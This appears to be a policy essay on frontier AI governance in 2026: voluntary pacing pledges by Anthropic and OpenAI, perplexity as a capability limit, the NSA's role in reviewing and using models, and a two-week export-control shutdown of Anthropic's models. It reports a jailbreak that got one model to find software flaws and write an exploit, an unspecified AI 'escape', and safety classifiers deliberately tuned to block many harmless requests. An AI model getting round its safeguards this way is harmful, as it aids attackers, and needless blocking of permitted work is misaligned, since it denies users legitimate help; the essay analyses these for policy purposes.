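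OpenAI's pause is decent evidence that a developer can stop itself. It covered internal work, where the danger had appeared, and OpenAI later said that it came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI also decided how serious the escape was and what would count as fixing it, and no outsider could have kept the pause in place.

Anthropic's own measures came in a second essay on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several voluntary steps, which Parekh notes he called experiments rather than permanent commitments:

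- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next models, the first stage of training, from November until at least January, to protect their weights better and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.
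- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work could still use it.
- It was moving more than 100 staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved already.
- It had restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

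The pause on general release does the least to reduce the danger that worried Amodei most. Better classifiers protect the public from customers who would misuse a model. But Anthropic still has the model, and after the 14 days its researchers can use it to build the next one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that weeks earlier Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its lead might therefore grow during the pause. Only the waiting period and the delay to pretraining restrict how Anthropic uses AI internally.

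### OpenAI's limits without a number

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

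They gave no figure for the first limit. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they also did not say who would check that developers kept to it or what would happen to one that exceeded it. Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to an opening proposal, but a company cannot break a limit that has no number. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *governance of superintelligence* (2023) that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design it. Their 2026 proposal does not include a design either.

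### Perplexity, and who gets to measure it

The 2026 essay does suggest a unit for the limits. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to guess each next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Suppose it gave probability p₁ to the first piece that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N pieces. Then

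loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give 1, so lower scores are better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On 22 November he published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, while acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

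Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Between those two models, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. The scores have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, and an internal model does better than anything released. OpenAI admits that it measured the scores on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

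On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems by practising. Some of his examples appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

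| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also warns that a developer could shift its loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. He adds that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

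The score depends on choices made by whoever computes it, including how to split up the text. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second will have a perplexity of about 5.7. An evaluator can correct for this, but must also choose which text to use and make sure it was not in the model's training data. At present each company measures its loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but not the scores. A developer close to a limit would have a strong incentive to make these choices in its own favour, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

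Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than one number, but the developer would still hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes that outside evaluators monitor such figures. Someone would also have to decide what score is too dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

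### Whether the company in front should set the pace

The political commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way. Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to a company that is already ahead.

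Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills, working alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators get similar pay, he argues, the money will come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron.

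This arrangement was tested in the autumn, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This is much better than no access, and Anthropic's reason may well be sincere. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, because the company being assessed decided which evidence they could see.

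The developers reply that they are acting on their own because no law sets the rules. OpenAI argues that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and in October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to act quickly. Competition law also restricts agreements among rivals to slow down. In November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including outside tests that could block a model. His request answers part of Karpf's objection, since a company that only wanted to regulate itself would be unlikely to ask for them.

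It does not answer the separate criticism that the leading companies help create the race they want governments to slow. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier so that others copy its safety practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate, as he thinks they are.

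The waiting period shows how far competition limits what a company will do alone. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has given itself 14. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, 14 days is about a sixth of that lead, while 60 to 90 days could use up two-thirds or all of it. Anthropic can reasonably say that it can't wait longer unless its rivals must too. In that case, it chose 14 days because of competition, and Amodei's own proposal implies that the right wait is at least four times as long.

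## The NSA's role in reviewing and using frontier models

Amodei wants the law to make developers wait before they use a new model for research. The federal review that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary and covers only hacking ability. It also depends on the judgement of the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers.

### An agency that attacks and defends

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence by intercepting communications, breaking codes and getting into networks. It also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, including those that hold classified information, and publishes security advice for everyone else. Its director also runs Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking organisation.

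The two missions support each other, because people who break into networks know how attackers think. They conflict when the NSA finds a flaw in a product that Americans and foreign targets both use. If it tells the manufacturer, Americans become safer, but the NSA loses a way to spy on those targets. In 2013 President Obama's review panel recommended moving most of the defensive work to a separate agency. The government never did so, and in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive staff into one directorate. It created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, but both sides still answer to the same director.

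### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, none of whom can veto the decision. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has only a consulting role.

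Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them. The wording is ambiguous because the director makes "such a determination", which could refer to the earlier clause about the threshold or the one about sharing. Either way, a developer cannot opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that developers can decline the program but "can't decline the label".

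The rest is voluntary. Under the framework that the order describes, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The word "other" implies that the government, which assesses the model, is also one of the trusted partners. The third step also gives the government some control of capabilities, because it helps decide who else may use the model early. The White House text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

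The order explicitly requires no licence or preclearance, so a developer can refuse access and release its model on schedule. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, welcomed the 30-day period because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short.

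In practice the government may have gone further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but does not name the models or his sources. The public knows of one such intervention, the June export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline. The review framework due in August remains unpublished. If VandeHei is right, developers already face something close to the preclearance that the order disclaims, with no published rules and no obvious way to appeal.

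### The NSA's own use of Mythos

NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba, who said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, also promised that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law, according to Defense One. In June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has confirmed this and that nobody has said which systems he meant.

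Rudd was probably describing an authorised test. Defense One (2026) cited an official who said that NSA red teams, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing until they lost access in June. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. Axios' *Scoop* had already cited two anonymous sources who said that the agency was using Mythos Preview, but neither the NSA nor Anthropic confirmed this, and it was unclear how the agency was using the model. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

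The evidence for offensive use is weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. According to the report, Mythos could help break into networks in China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Semafor also reported the hacking claim but added no evidence of its own. The claim is plausible because attacking foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, but no official has confirmed it.

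None of these accounts establishes whether the NSA used one grant of access for both purposes. If it did, a programme meant to help defenders also gave an attacker access. If the report about the engineers is accurate, there is also a conflict in the other direction, because an agency that relies on a company's staff to run its tools has a reason to review that company's next model leniently.

### How the government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

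The US government already has a procedure for weighing attack against defence, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The government uses the process to decide whether to tell the maker about a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, so that the maker can fix it, or to keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

The White House published the current charter in November 2017. It set up a board with members from ten bodies: the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat. A White House cybersecurity official directs the process, which has four main stages:

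1. The agency that found the flaw submits it and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot reach a consensus, the board votes and the majority wins. A dissatisfied agency can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
4. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

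Members consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether a fix would work. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work. They also consider what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out.

The public evidence on how well this works is mixed. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked certain cryptographic certificates, and took public credit for reporting it.

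The worst known failure involved EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows that the NSA reportedly kept secret for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. Many victims had not installed the fix, so the NSA's delay in disclosure was only part of the cause.

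Congress later required annual reports with an unclassified section. The first public count, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 flaws that the government had disclosed. It omitted the number the government kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share disclosed. The charter also allows agreements with partners to restrict disclosure, which could exempt flaws that an agency buys from a contractor on condition of secrecy.

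The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of attack tools and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of bugs and estimated a rate of 15% to 20%. If others find a given flaw with probability r each year, the chance that it remains secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. After five years, that chance is about 75% at RAND's rate and 33% at a rate of 20%. If AI raised the rate to an illustrative 50%, the chance would fall to 3%. By making flaws easier to find, AI therefore weakens the argument for secrecy, even for an agency that cares mainly about intelligence.

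A covered frontier model gets less scrutiny than a single flaw:

| | A software flaw under the 2017 charter | A frontier model under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to tell the maker | Whether the model is "covered" |
| Who decides | A board of ten bodies, by majority if necessary | The NSA's director, after consulting others |
| Criteria | Published | Classified |
| If an agency disagrees | It can go to the National Security Council | The order provides no procedure |
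| Later review | Every year, if the flaw stays secret | None required |
| Public reporting | A yearly count of disclosures | None required |

The comparison is imperfect, because the developer already knows about its own model. But the order does not require anyone to weigh the benefits of letting the NSA attack with a model against the harm to everyone else. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would cover the flaws that the NSA finds with the model, but only one at a time, and it might not cope with the volume. Breaking Defense reports that models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The order's new clearinghouse, which the Treasury forms with the NSA and CISA, is meant to validate flaws and coordinate fixes. However, the order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or bar the NSA from exploiting what the clearinghouse learns.

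### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm is worse than an ordinary software flaw because so many products depend on the same mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected a system in use, but the next ones did, and the companies handled them differently.

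In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

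Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. According to VandeHei, private talks had begun in the summer, and the public warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users could do and a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal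 rules or who would enforce them.

The joint statement mentions neither a pause nor a request. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). It could deny slowing technology in general and still have asked companies to stop one kind of work. Several outlets have reported the request, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, so some request seems likely, though its terms remain uncertain.

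### Why the NSA might want a secret kept

The NSA had strong reasons to warn the public. American agencies and companies use the same cryptography as everyone else, and foreign governments may find the same weaknesses. The agency deserves credit for acting against part of its own interest, since foreign targets that move to stronger codes will become harder to read.

Keeping the attack methods secret is easier to defend than hiding that the problem exists. Organisations need time to replace old cryptography, and publishing an attack would help criminals before the replacements are ready. The same secrecy could also help the NSA read messages protected by the old cryptography for as long as people keep using it. Outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more, since both lead to the same decision. Seeing new results first would strengthen the NSA's motive to keep weaknesses secret so it can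 read messages, because it could learn of a weakness before the people who depend on the cryptography.

Both readings have some historical support. In the 1970s the NSA quietly helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher, against a kind of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. It also encouraged a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had put a back door in a standard for generating random numbers, and the US standards institute later withdrew the standard.

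Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports coordinating with security agencies and disclosing dangerous findings carefully, but she opposes holding back the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust cryptography because experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it, so stopping those attempts would leave weaknesses in place. She also warns against assuming that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

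Her case against slowing research is strong if rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of that lead. Her argument is weaker if China would struggle to find the attacks alone but could steal them, which VandeHei says was one fear among intelligence officials. A short pause to secure the laboratories could then make sense, but a long one would still leave defenders ignorant of the attacks.

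Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer, fears that restricting what customers can do with AI models would reduce independent research in cryptography, as the NSA has sought to do at various times for half a century. The essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré* describes rules that Anthropic announced on about 8 December, which bar all customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected the rules to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but admitted that they might block legitimate work, including the design of new codes. Because the field is small, even that share of sessions could include much of its work.

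Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. In 2017, after WannaCry, he had criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws. His newer proposal would keep these abilities from most criminals, but it would also let the government use them while forbidding everyone else to.

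### The case for the NSA as reviewer

The best argument for the arrangement comes from VandeHei, who says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. Judging whether a model can hack well requires skilled hackers, and some of what they know is classified. An outside laboratory could not safely test a model against the government's secret networks. If Warner's account is accurate, early access let the NSA learn before an enemy did that those networks were exposed.

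That is a good reason to have the NSA run tests, but a weaker reason to let its director set the threshold, because that choice also affects hospitals, software companies and researchers, and the agency has no special expertise in those effects. The tester also doesn't need to get access directly from the developer. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they got Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, which belongs to a civilian science ministry. A civilian body in that position could in principle attach conditions before the intelligence agency begins work. CAISI could play a similar part in the United States, though it would still need the NSA's advice. Its parent institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before and after release, and VandeHei reports that the companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their cryptographic progress.

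Early access is also necessary, because defenders have to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. But most of the software that needs fixing belongs to private companies, and under the order the government gets access before they do. Giving agencies a few weeks to test their own systems seems reasonable, but offensive use would also be most valuable in those weeks, because fewer defenders have the model. Giving CISA and software makers access on the first day would help defenders more.

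### What limits the NSA's use of a model under review

The White House order does little to limit how the government uses the models it reviews. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. The word "use" is the only direct reference to limits on what the government may do with a model, and the order leaves the content of those limits to the framework. The order does not restrict use to testing, forbid offensive operations or separate the reviewers from the NSA's hackers.

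The other provisions offer limited protection. The 30-day limit restricts how early the government can get a model, but the order does not require the NSA to give it up afterwards. The ban on mandatory licensing protects a developer's freedom to release a model, but does not limit how the NSA uses it. A general clause requires agencies to follow applicable law, but existing surveillance law permits the NSA to break into many foreign networks. Under the last section, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the agency ignored a restriction.

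Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum with a contrasting aim. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies therefore have a duty to adopt models that some of them also review. The memorandum also requires the systems to be reliable and controllable and their use to be lawful. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

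A developer could still write its own limits into an agreement with the government before handing over a model, and a court might enforce that agreement even though it could not enforce the order. But developers may hesitate to insist on such limits after the NSA's parent department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

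## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Executive Order 14409 let developers refuse a government review. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreigners, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including parts of the NSA. The government had never before halted a frontier model that the public was already using. It chose who got one of the models back first, though it did not take either model for itself.

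### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that block hacking requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably reach something harmless.

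Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

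A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. Violating this requirement could bring civil and criminal penalties.

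The ban covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as sending it to that person's home country. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

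The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

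Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the government might have defended the order. Fable users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

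Two outside checks on the order began, but slowly. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick. Their questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), included whether he had followed the required public-notice process, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and who would decide to restore access. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so even a quick victory in court would have helped users little.

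### What set off the order

White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's side says that the government gave no details of the threat and that the company never refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

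The two sides even disagree about where Amodei was. An official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two sides may have just interpreted much of the rest differently. Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and officials who wanted the model down could easily have taken that as a refusal.

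Whether he was right is a technical question. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

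Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts approved of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate. It is unclear whether Lutnick asked them before he acted.

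The case for intervening rests on what Anthropic had said about its own product. In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the government would have grounds to act, as it would with other dangerous technologies. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued more harshly, in a post that Kahn quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Both arguments would justify an order against a model whose safeguards had failed badly, but they give much less support to an order over a jailbreak that gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

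Another explanation is that officials were worried about who already had Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo adds that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. This is a possible conflict of interest, because the *Post*'s account makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

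Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, although Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the controls. The dispute over Glasswing would explain a restriction on Mythos, but not why the public lost access to Fable. It also suggests that officials wanted a say in who used the models, as well as in whether they were safe to release.

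### Who got access back, and what Anthropic promised

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress on the risks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

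Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The drawback is that it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company made four commitments:

1. It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
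2. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
3. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

No published agreement made these commitments a condition of lifting the controls, and Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. But Anthropic announced them together with the withdrawal of the controls, after talks in which officials had said the restrictions would end once it dealt with their concerns. The executive order had made early access voluntary, and after 18 days of export controls Anthropic promised to provide more of it.

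The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. With a common scale, Amodei and Bessent could have argued about how severe the jailbreak was instead of whose judgement to trust, although the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

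### The NSA lost access too

The shutdown also affected the NSA, which had reportedly asked for controls. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter. One said some NSA analysts had learned they would lose the model. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The red teams also lost Mythos 5 because their access was through Glasswing.

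The government halted the models for two weeks but did not gain the use of them, which counts against the view that governments stop AI models in order to keep them. It lost some of its own access to Mythos 5, apparently because the NSA depended on Anthropic to provide the model. An agency with its own copy of the weights could have kept using it. Anthropic did have the weights, and nothing in the order prevented its American employees from using the models inside the company, so the developer kept the capability.

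That changed on 26 June, when Lutnick's annex let the government decide who else could use Mythos 5. Federal agencies were among the first to get it back.

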